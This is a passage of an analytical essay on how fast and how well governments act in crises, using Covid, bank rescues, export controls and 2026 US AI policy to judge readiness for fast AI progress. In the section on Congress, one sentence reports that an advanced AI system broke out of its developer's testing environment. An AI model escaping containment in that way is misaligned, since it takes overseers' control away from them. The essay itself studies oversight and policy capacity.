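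Alexander says in his introduction to Plan A that the scenario is partly meant as a minimum standard, so that readers ask what outcome any other policy would lead to and whether it would be as good as Plan A's. Krier's proposal does poorly on this test because he says little about who would step in if an error proved too dangerous to repeat. The test is a bit unfair, though, since Plan A's good outcome depends on America making only good choices.

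### Sleepwalk bias

These critics all expect governments to disappoint, but they may be underestimating how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that forecasters tend to make this mistake. Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Others expected environmental collapse, resource shortages, or chaos when computers that stored years as two digits reached the year 2000. Schubert thinks most of these dangers could have led to catastrophe if people had not acted.

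He gives two reasons for the bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. People also confuse forecasts with warnings. A warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts, and it may not frighten anyone, because everybody knows that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming, but if it alarms people enough that they prevent the disaster, it turns out to be false.

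Yudkowsky and Soares may be deliberately predicting failure in order to prevent it. They say that humanity would probably respond badly to a warning shot, but also that they wrote their book to raise an alarm. They would be delighted if governments proved their forecast wrong by agreeing to a halt next year.

Schubert's readers replied with cases in which people did sleepwalk into disaster. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War and failed. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union while still fighting Britain, even though German generals had long agreed that Germany must never again fight on two fronts. The crew of the *Titanic* didn't fill the lifeboats, even though the ship took over two and a half hours to sink. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders assumed that the authorities had learned to prevent recessions.

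Schubert replied that he had claimed only that people sleepwalk less often than others expect, not that they never do. This is fair, and to refute him critics would need cases in which forecasters expected a sensible response and didn't get one. The 2008 crisis seems to be one such case, since the commenter says the traders relied on the authorities to keep them safe.

Another reader cited the cartoonist Scott Adams, who claims that humanity always avoids slow-moving disasters, such as famine and running out of oil. Others replied that climate change is slow-moving and already doing damage. They also doubted that anyone had planned the peaceful collapse of the Soviet Union, which removed much of the danger of nuclear war. The list is weak evidence because examples are easy to find on both sides. One reader suggested collecting a representative sample of past predictions and checking how they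 turned out, but thought this would be hard.

Schubert later added that sleepwalking is more likely when the disaster comes too fast or is hard to foresee, when voters care more about other things, when countries are in conflict or leave the work to each other, and when the problem is technically harder than it looked. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that superintelligence meets all of these conditions, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reject at least the first. Knowing about the bias is therefore a reason to be a little more hopeful about governments in general, but it isn't enough to predict how they will handle AI.

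Schubert also warns that optimistic predictions can be self-defeating. If officials believe Google's chief executive when he says humanity will rally, they have less reason to act.

### Speed, alarm and late action

The disagreement about speed should be the easiest to narrow. A commenter from the AI Futures Project invited critics to say when they expect AI to pass particular milestones, even if their answer is hundreds of years from now or never. If people gave similar dates but still disagreed about policy, they would know that they differed about society. Another commenter suspected that such disagreements are common, and that many people the AI Futures Project thinks disbelieve in superintelligence do expect AI to become that capable, but expect it to change the world less.

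*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) offers a more careful test than the Covid analogy of whether an alarming event would produce an effective response. The event has to happen early enough, be vivid, sudden and surprising, and be clearly linked to AI. It also has to turn people against further AI development, and somebody must have a suitable policy ready. An AI-assisted pandemic would be vivid, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and people would want AI to help develop the vaccine.

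Cyberattacks are easier to connect to AI, but people may get used to them. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage but caused queues at petrol stations and led the White House to get involved. Even after an attack like that, governments would probably turn to AI for defence. The post concludes that there may be no warning shot that prompts the right response.

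That conclusion depends on what counts as the right response. The post treats it as a failure if society reacts to a disaster by becoming more resilient and leaves AI development alone, but Narayanan and Kapoor would call that a success. The two sides could therefore agree on every fact about a government's response to a cyberattack and still disagree about whether the government had responded well.

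They also disagree about whether governments can safely wait. If AI spreads slowly, governments can act after they see harm, and acting earlier risks suppressing something useful on weak evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think a halt gets harder every month as algorithms improve, and would get even harder once AI systems could do much of the research themselves. In their view, governments that waited would need more intrusive measures and would be more likely to fail.

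A warning shot late in this process would help only governments that had prepared for it. A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* expects a disaster to move the world from failure to success only if the world was already close to success. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with the attacks of September 11, 2001. The United States afterward overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials had already wanted to. They recommend that governments start tracking AI chips internationally now, even if their leaders aren't yet convinced of the danger, so that those leaders can still intervene if they change their minds.

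## How quickly governments act in a crisis

A late warning is useful only to a government that can act on it in time. The table gives the delays from warning to decision and from decision to effect for six past crises and for the American response to Anthropic's flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview. Each figure in brackets is the time since the event in the previous column.

| Case | First credible warning | Decision | Effect |
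|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Covid border checks | 31 December 2019: reports of pneumonia in Wuhan | Same day: inspect passengers from Wuhan | Checks begin the same day |
| UK, Covid lockdown | 7 January 2020: official briefing on the Wuhan cases | 23 March (11 weeks) | Daily deaths peak in early April (about 2 weeks) |
| US, Covid relief | 3 January 2020: Chinese officials alert the head of the US disease agency | 27 March (12 weeks) | First payments in mid-April (about 2 weeks) |
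| US, Operation Warp Speed | 3 January 2020: the same alert | 15 May (19 weeks) | First vaccinations on 14 December (30 weeks) |
| US, bank rescue | 15 September 2008: Lehman Brothers fails | 3 October (18 days) | First money reaches banks on 28 October (25 days) |
| US, atomic bomb | August 1939: Einstein's letter to the president | December 1941 (28 months) | First test in July 1945 (43 months) |
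| US, Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026: Anthropic restricts the model | 29 September: accord with six companies (nearly 6 months) | Outside auditors due by 31 December (3 months) |

The starting dates are debatable. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve had to help rescue Bear Stearns, another investment bank. If that was the first credible warning, the decision to rescue the banks took more than six months instead of 18 days. The Covid inquiry's website lists the British briefing of 7 January alongside Atherton's *Wuhan Novel Coronavirus* (2020), a notice from the Welsh chief medical officer. The briefing concerned only a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Scientists at Imperial College London published their first estimate of the virus's fatality rate on 11 February, and counting from then shortens the British delay to six weeks.

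In hindsight, people also focus on the warnings that came true and overlook cases where officials would have been right to wait for better evidence. In 1976 the US government took about six weeks to decide to vaccinate the whole country against a new swine flu. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and researchers linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness.

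### Britain's lost month

Britain's delay in responding to Covid-19 is unusually well documented because a public inquiry has spent years reconstructing it. In the *Module 2 Report*, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". Scientific advisers had learned that the virus had spread beyond China and was making more people seriously ill in China than official figures showed. All four UK governments knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80 percent of the population.

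UK ministers announced voluntary measures such as social distancing on 16 March 2020 and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. A lockdown was already unavoidable by the time they first considered one, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025).

Some of the delay came from scientific caution. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, whose group had published the February estimate, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in a statement (2023) that official advisers wanted comparable figures from several independent groups. Their consensus statement didn't include a fatality rate until after 1 March. Ferguson later estimated that the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that rate, infections more than triple during each week spent waiting for agreement.

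Citing modelling by Ferguson's team, Hallett reported that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two longstanding critics of lockdowns, accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*).

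The Office for Statistics Regulation made a narrower complaint in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The inquiry's summary had said that modelling "established" the number, which overstated its certainty. The summary also misdescribed the model by mentioning only an earlier lockdown. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures by a week. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week too late.

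The regulator's correction changes which delay looks most harmful. Hallett thought that earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. The statistician Simon Wood inferred from death records that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began. If they are right, the government's most harmful delay was in introducing its mildest measures, which it could have ordered in February with much less political courage than a lockdown required.

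Acting faster would not have been enough if the measures themselves were wrong. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) argues that, on any reasonable estimate, Britain's restrictions cost far more per year of life saved than the £30,000 the health service usually accepts for a new drug. Large economic shocks also shorten lives, so according to the paper it is not clear that the measures saved more life than was lost through their economic effects. This objection applies much less to cheap early steps such as more testing.

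Delays in the UK's response to Covid-19 continued even after its governments understood the virus. By 13 March 2020 it was clear that only slowing the spread risked overwhelming hospitals, and the lockdown came ten days later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* notes that the Welsh government was told on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and introduced them 18 days later. England also waited until November for its second lockdown. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. Experience of one disaster therefore didn't reliably make governments faster, which weakens the case for expecting a warning shot from AI to do so.

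### What came quickly and what didn't

Aschenbrenner is right that governments spent money and ordered closures very quickly once they were frightened. On 17 March 2020, six days before the lockdown, the British government announced £20 billion of spending and £330 billion of loan guarantees, which the Institute for Government put at 15 percent of national income. On 19 March, California became the first American state to order everyone to stay at home, and most other states had followed by early April.

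Governments can spend money, issue orders and impose bans as soon as leaders decide to, provided that the necessary laws and payment systems already exist. Responses that depend on staff, new systems or inspection take longer because governments have to build that capacity first.

The American bank rescue shows the difference within a single programme. Congress approved $700 billion mainly so that the Treasury could buy troubled mortgage assets from banks. Officials would have had to value thousands of complicated assets and design a way to buy them. Within two weeks the Treasury switched to buying shares in the banks, and nine large banks agreed to take part almost immediately. In November the Treasury gave up the plan to buy the assets.

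Britain's wage-support scheme seems to be an exception, since it needed a working system and still began paying employers about a month after the government announced it. *Decision making in a crisis* (Nickson, Thomas and Mullens-Burgess, 2020) judged that the government made its economic decisions much better than those on testing and lockdown. One reason was that the Treasury worked from the start with the tax officials who would run the economic measures (Civil Service World's *Ministers relied too much on SAGE for answers early in coronavirus outbreak*). But those officials also had payroll records for nearly every employer in the country, so they had done the slow part of the work years earlier, for a different purpose.

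Taiwan's speed has a similar explanation. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, it set up a permanent command centre for outbreaks, and in early 2020 it could quickly combine its health insurance and travel records to identify people at risk. Seven people in Taiwan died of Covid that year. South Korea, which had changed its laws after a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus, approved its first commercial Covid test on 4 February 2020.

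Britain and the United States had to build much of their testing and contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic, and America's first test kits were faulty. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, found that Britain's inadequate system for testing and tracing made a national lockdown more likely. Officials who couldn't find infected people had to tell everyone to stay at home. A government without AI inspectors could face a similar problem, because if it can't tell which models are dangerous, it has to stop all of them or none.

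In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted" in responding to AI, as it was with Covid. He still expects it to start an AGI project, but much of what the project needs, such as vetted staff and secure buildings, takes a long time to put in place even if the money comes quickly.

### Vaccines and the atomic bomb

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and buy Covid vaccines, is better evidence for him. Vaccines normally take years, partly because companies wait for one stage to succeed before paying for the next. The government paid manufacturers to make doses during the trials, so that millions would be ready if a vaccine worked, though taxpayers would lose the money if it failed. The first Americans outside a trial received a dose seven months after the government announced the programme.

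The US government started late but got help from companies that were already developing vaccines. Moderna gave its vaccine to a first volunteer on 16 March 2020, two months before the government announced Operation Warp Speed. Pfizer developed its vaccine with BioNTech without Warp Speed's development money, though it had an advance order worth almost $2 billion. Officials mostly supplied money and logistics to firms that already knew how to make vaccines and wanted to sell them.

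The programme slowed when it needed many more workers. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December 2020, but only about three million had received a dose by then. State and local health departments had to find staff and book appointments with little time or money to prepare.

A government that wants AI companies to build something faster could copy Operation Warp Speed. A government that wants to inspect those companies would find the program harder to copy. Vaccine makers and officials both wanted doses as soon as possible, while an AI company may lose money every week an inspection continues.

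American officials took more than two years after Einstein's letter to start work on the atomic bomb in earnest. Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted the letter, believed that official short-sightedness and sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. According to Aschenbrenner, the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full effort began that December, the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

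After that, the army built entire factory towns and tested a bomb in 43 months. That was very fast for a project of that size, but a similar effort would be far too slow if an intelligence explosion lasted a year. The Manhattan Project shows that the United States can build on a huge scale over several years, but even a war, nearly unlimited money and thousands of good scientists didn't reduce the time to months.

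### From "hoax" to an audit deadline

Until March 2026 the Trump administration mostly treated AI regulation as an obstacle to beating China. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, traces this policy through an action plan, an executive order and legislative recommendations. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, and by October the administration had a de facto licensing system. Zvi remarked in his post on Plan A that an accurate description of the government's response to Mythos would have sounded "fantastical" a few months earlier.

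The president's public position changed even faster. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and six companies signed a safety accord, and on 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Officials were probably already preparing the accord when he dismissed the danger, so his words were a poor guide to what the government was doing.

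By mid-October the White House's AI task force had adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also started a 120-day clock and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Setting deadlines took longer. The accord contained promises but no dates (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The task force and the companies agreed the first deadlines on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX now have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*),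 and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

Congress has written bills quickly but passed none of them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft on 4 June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). On 23 July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* called that seven-week turnaround "astounding" for Congress. In the week the bill was introduced, an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, according to a sponsor quoted by Rep. Trahan's office. Lawmakers could respond within days because they had been working on the text for weeks.

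Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing of advanced models (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026, they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

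*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which in effect would write the administration's current practice into law. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

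Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that "a very, very long wait". It may still be realistic, because there aren't yet enough evaluators. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology likewise argues that a similar proposal, which would require a safety check before release, would have force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute adds that with only about five leading companies, government testing might be faster to set up than a new industry of private assessors.

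The European Union passed its law first, but much of it does not yet apply. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban applied within about four months.

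The European delay happened partly because the technical standards that companies were meant to follow weren't ready. Europe was also partly unwilling to act. Chatham House describes a retreat from safety towards "competitiveness" under pressure from industry and fear of an American backlash. It also argues that durable international rules for AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. If so, governments would start negotiating those rules, their slowest work, when they had the least time.

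### Eight months in AI 2027

In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials in February 2027, and the Oversight Committee votes eight months later, in October. The bank rescue, the British lockdown and American Covid relief each took less than four months to go from warning to effect. Operation Warp Speed took eleven months, and the atomic bomb took almost six years. The response to Mythos reached a signed accord after nearly six months and should produce its first auditors after nearly nine.

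Eight months is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a government would take to do what the scenario's government does by October, which is mainly to amend a contract and appoint a committee. The pattern of months of hesitation followed by weeks of action is also familiar. Events in the autumn of 2026 count against the claim that real governments could never move that fast.

The slowdown ending is much less plausible, because its rules for tamper-resistant chips reach every manufacturer within two months of the vote. Operation Warp Speed took seven months to get a vaccine authorized, even though the companies involved had already begun the work.

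As AI research speeds up, more progress happens during a delay of the same length. At its September 2027 pace, OpenBrain would make about nine years' worth of algorithmic progress in the 65 days that Washington took to put dates on its accord. If Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act on the day of the February briefing, most of the Act's measures would have taken effect in August 2028, ten months after the October 2027 vote.

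The emergency halting orders would have been available in time, and they are the best answer to this problem. A ban can give a government the months it needs to build an inspectorate. Plan A also starts with a halt to training, but Zvi notes that Plan A expects a president to adopt such a plan only in 2029, a year before it expects superintelligence without one. The ban would have to hold for some time before anyone could properly check compliance, and the longer that took, the more a company or a rival country could gain by cheating.

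Both optimists and pessimists about government speed can find support in this record. Optimists tend to cite money and orders, while pessimists cite tests and inspectors. The most useful evidence would be the date when a government first stops or delays an AI model because its own inspectors, or auditors with legal powers, found something wrong. Contracts with auditors on 31 December wouldn't settle the matter, since a company can sign one without giving the auditor any power over a release. If such an enforced inspection came within about a year of Mythos, by April 2027, governments could plausibly build slow tools during a gradual AI takeoff. If the next serious warning led to one within two or three months, even the faster scenarios might leave enough time. But if American officials still rely on voluntary audits in 2028, any plan that needs inspectors should assume they will take years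 to arrive.

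## How well governments carry out what they decide

Meeting a 31 December deadline for hiring AI auditors would not show that Washington's auditors can do the job. Before Covid, Britain had a pandemic strategy, a series of exercises and a board to act on their results. In 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed that it was among the best-prepared countries in the world. But Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that Britain was "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency.

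### Plans, exercises and test kits

Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. In the worst case officials considered in 2019, a new flu would kill 820,000 people. They planned mainly to cope with the casualties and gave little thought to stopping the virus from spreading. When Covid came, the government abandoned the strategy almost at once.

It was sensible to prepare for flu, which had caused several pandemics, but a mistake to prepare for little else after two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had caused outbreaks abroad. In February 2016 officials rehearsed a large MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice and identified 12 actions. These included a plan to expand testing, a paper on how South Korea had contained the disease, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody finished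 the paper or the work on quarantine.

Exercise Cygnus, that October, was much bigger. For three days more than 950 people acted out the seventh week of a flu pandemic that affected up to half the population. According to the exercise report, Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Ministers met the following February to discuss pandemic flu and asked for a board to improve readiness, but according to Hallett nobody at the meeting referred to the report's conclusion. By August 2017 a senior official was warning that the programme lacked resources. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while many emergency planners were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for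 the wrong pandemic*.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. He believed there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". That reassurance may have led him to ask fewer questions than he would have if there had been no board.

The exercises also left out the hardest tasks. Cygnus started in week seven, so nobody practised stopping the virus early, and only eight of the 42 local emergency partnerships took part. No British exercise before Covid tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Public Health England, the agency responsible for tracing contacts, called a few hundred cases "large scale". Its system had worked well for Ebola, when Britain had three cases and the virus spread to nobody else, but the agency had no plan for tracing the contacts of thousands of people.

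American officials ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, in Washington and 12 states in 2019. The draft *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* noted that the government had set aside too little money for a severe flu pandemic, and that states didn't know whether they could redirect federal grants to fight one. Pulse's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded* attributes the lack of action to the planning being done many layers down in the bureaucracy, where neither Congress nor the White House paid it enough attention.

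But the Americans had much less time than the British. The draft circulated in October 2019, and HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, the month the virus reached the United States. Even a diligent government would have struggled to get new money from Congress in three months. Cygnus is better evidence of incompetence, because British officials had more than three years.

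America's faulty test kits had a more technical cause. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed a Covid test within weeks and began sending kits to state laboratories in early February 2020. Many of them got positive results from samples that contained no virus. CDC scientists later found that synthetic viral material had contaminated one component, and that the ingredients of another could react with each other. Other laboratories could have made up for the mistake, but they needed federal authorisation to use their own tests, and regulators didn't relax that rule until 29 February. Any plan, including one for monitoring AI chips, runs the same risk if it relies on one agency's new equipment working the first time.

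Britain did some things very well in the same crisis. Its statistical office set up a survey that tracked infections across the whole population, and the government's chief scientific adviser said that it "came to be admired around the world". Officials had to build it from scratch. Between 2009 and January 2020, the health department had committed only about £3.8 million to research projects designed to stay on standby until a new disease appeared.

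### Whether preparedness scores predicted deaths

The Global Health Security Index rates 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Its first edition, in 2019, put the United States first and Britain second. Both countries then suffered badly from Covid, and early studies found that high-scoring countries tended to report more deaths than low-scoring ones.

That comparison was unfair to the high-scoring countries, which tend to have older populations and to count their dead more thoroughly. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), countries with higher scores had slightly more reported deaths 300 days after their first case. After the researchers corrected for missing data and age, a 10 percent higher score was associated with about 10 percent fewer deaths, although the true reduction could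 plausibly have been anywhere from zero to almost 20 percent.

More careful studies still reach different conclusions. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They estimated how many people caught the virus and what share of them died, then adjusted for factors such as age, altitude, season, income and body weight. The remaining differences between countries had no meaningful connection with preparedness scores, but countries where people trusted the government and each other more had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13 percent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40 percent. But people also trust each other more in countries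 with less inequality and corruption, so something other than trust may explain the lower infection rates.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable verdict. They looked at excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021. For each country they calculated

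mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected at American Covid death rates for each age group

The ratio divides a country's excess deaths by the number of people it would have lost if each of its age groups had died at the American rate. A country with 5,000 excess deaths that would have lost 10,000 people at American rates has a ratio of 0.5. The world average was 1.79. After adjusting for income, Ledesma and colleagues found that each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

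Both studies corrected for age and under-reporting and used estimates from the same institute, but they differ in what they counted and what else they adjusted for. Bollyky and colleagues studied infections and the death rate among infected people separately, so a country that did slightly better on each might not stand out on either. They also adjusted for smoking, air pollution and body weight, some of which may themselves reflect how well a country is governed. The later study counted excess deaths, which include people who died of other causes because hospitals were overwhelmed. A well-prepared country might have prevented some of those deaths.

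However, the favourable result vanished when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Many countries don't keep complete death records, so modellers have to fill the gaps, and the answer depends on how they do it. Several of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps publish the index.

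Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided much of the guesswork by using only 59 countries with complete monthly records. Across all 59, higher preparedness scores were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the association mostly disappeared within advanced economies and within emerging ones. The index may reflect little more than the difference between rich, stable countries and poorer ones. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, so preparedness could still have helped somewhat.

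| Study | Countries | Outcome | Link with higher preparedness scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Infections per person and deaths per infection | None of any size |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess deaths, adjusted for age | Fewer deaths, but not with other estimates of excess deaths |
| Jang and colleagues | 59 | Excess deaths | Fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021, but mostly not within each income group |

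The separate parts of the index are more informative than the total. Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between a country's total score and its mortality ratio, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship. The correlation was −0.60 for government effectiveness, a general measure of how well a government makes and implements policy, but only −0.12 for having exercised response plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. The United States had the highest total score in the 2021 edition but ranked 30th among 57 rich countries on the part of the index that includes government effectiveness, and 41st on its mortality ratio.

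This suggests that a government's record of getting ordinary things done is a better guide to how it will cope than whether it has an AI strategy, an AI institute and an annual exercise. The evidence isn't conclusive, because effectiveness scores rest partly on people's perceptions, and Bollyky and colleagues found no link between government effectiveness and the share of infected people who died.

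### Federal AI requirements

American federal agencies have a poor early record of carrying out AI policy. In 2022, researchers at Stanford checked whether agencies had obeyed two executive orders and a law about AI from 2019 and 2020. They could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 percent of 45 requirements. Nearly half the agencies they examined had not published the required list of their uses of AI, including some that were clearly using it.

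These tasks were easy compared with inspecting a frontier AI company, because an agency only had to write a plan or make a list, and nobody was trying to stop it. The researchers could see only public documents, so some agencies may have complied without leaving a public record, but several of the requirements were to publish something.

Agencies have improved since then. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set short deadlines and led each major agency to appoint a chief AI officer. In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it checked. The agencies' published lists of their AI uses grew from about 700 entries in 2023 to more than 1,700 in 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration kept the AI officers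 and the lists. So agencies that had been ignoring paperwork started doing it within about two years, once a named official had a deadline and the White House was paying attention. Supervising a company that doesn't want supervision is harder, and the best evidence on that comes from export controls.

### Keeping chips out of China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a small part of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules alongside controls on thousands of other products. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, although Southeast Asia is a major route for smuggled chips. Its budget was about $190 million a year until Congress raised it to roughly $235 million for 2026.

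Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled into China. The top of Epoch AI's estimated range for the total through the end of 2025 is more than five times the bottom. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and an inspector who opened a crate and checked the labels against the paperwork would have found that they matched.

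If Washington wants Chinese companies to have fewer chips and pay more for them, the controls can succeed even though some chips get through. Plan A relies on finding nearly all of the world's AI chips, which is far more than the bureau has ever achieved. A treaty would give inspectors access that the bureau lacks, because China would be helping to find the chips instead of buying them through intermediaries. But inspectors would still rely on sales records, which smugglers have several years' experience falsifying.

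Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally, by renting chips in data centres outside China. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in November 2026 that a new rule, in force since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To enforce it, officials will have to find out who a data centre's customers are. A company might rent the chips and sublet them to a company in another country without knowing that the final user is a Chinese laboratory. The bureau must now track contracts and logins as well as shipments, and it is too early to judge whether it can do this.

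### Who would inspect the AI companies

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-equipped government body for testing frontier models. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. For its first report on AI trends that December, it drew on evaluations of more than 30 advanced systems. It depends on companies to let it test their models before release, since no British law requires them to.

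Its American counterpart, CAISI, has had much less money. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. No statute lets CAISI demand a model before release either, though a company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House may find it hard to refuse a request.

The European Union's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order a model's withdrawal from the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. But in 2025 it had only about 125 staff, who also had to promote European AI research and help businesses adopt the technology. It may therefore find it harder to judge the quality of a company's safety tests than to fine the company for refusing to hand them over.

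The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares a wider group of 24 countries. The organisation is based in China, and researchers from Beijing wrote the report with contributions from experts abroad. They used public information up to the end of August 2026 to rate each country on 22 indicators, and counted how many countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for each indicator. They chose not to rank the countries or give them total scores.

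| Task | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Independent verification and compliance reviews | More than 40 percent |
| Responding to incidents and recovering | About 40 percent |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40 percent |
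| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

Countries did worst on the tasks that AI plans depend on most. A government can adopt a standard by voting for it, but controlling how companies deploy a model requires engineers, legal powers and a way to monitor those companies.

Even the higher figures may be too generous to governments. To get one of the top two ratings for laws and policies, a country needed only one qualifying AI rule and one investigation, regulatory meeting or decision about a particular AI product. The ratings could also be too harsh on secretive governments, because the researchers recorded a "no" whenever they couldn't find public evidence, and they left out military AI. More fundamentally, the World Internet Conference assessment, like the health security index, mostly measures whether arrangements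 exist. Britain had plenty of arrangements before Covid, but they didn't ensure a good response.

One of its criteria, on how a government manages its own use of AI, does require more. To get the top rating, a government has to show that it was audited and then acted on the auditors' recommendations. Under a similar rule for pandemics, Britain would have lost marks years before Covid for not carrying out all the recommendations from Exercise Cygnus.

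### How flying became safe

Governments have sometimes supervised complicated technology very well. In 1998 American officials and aviation companies set out to cut the risk of dying in an airline accident by 80 percent within ten years, and the risk fell by 83 percent. From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of an American airliner killed more than one person.

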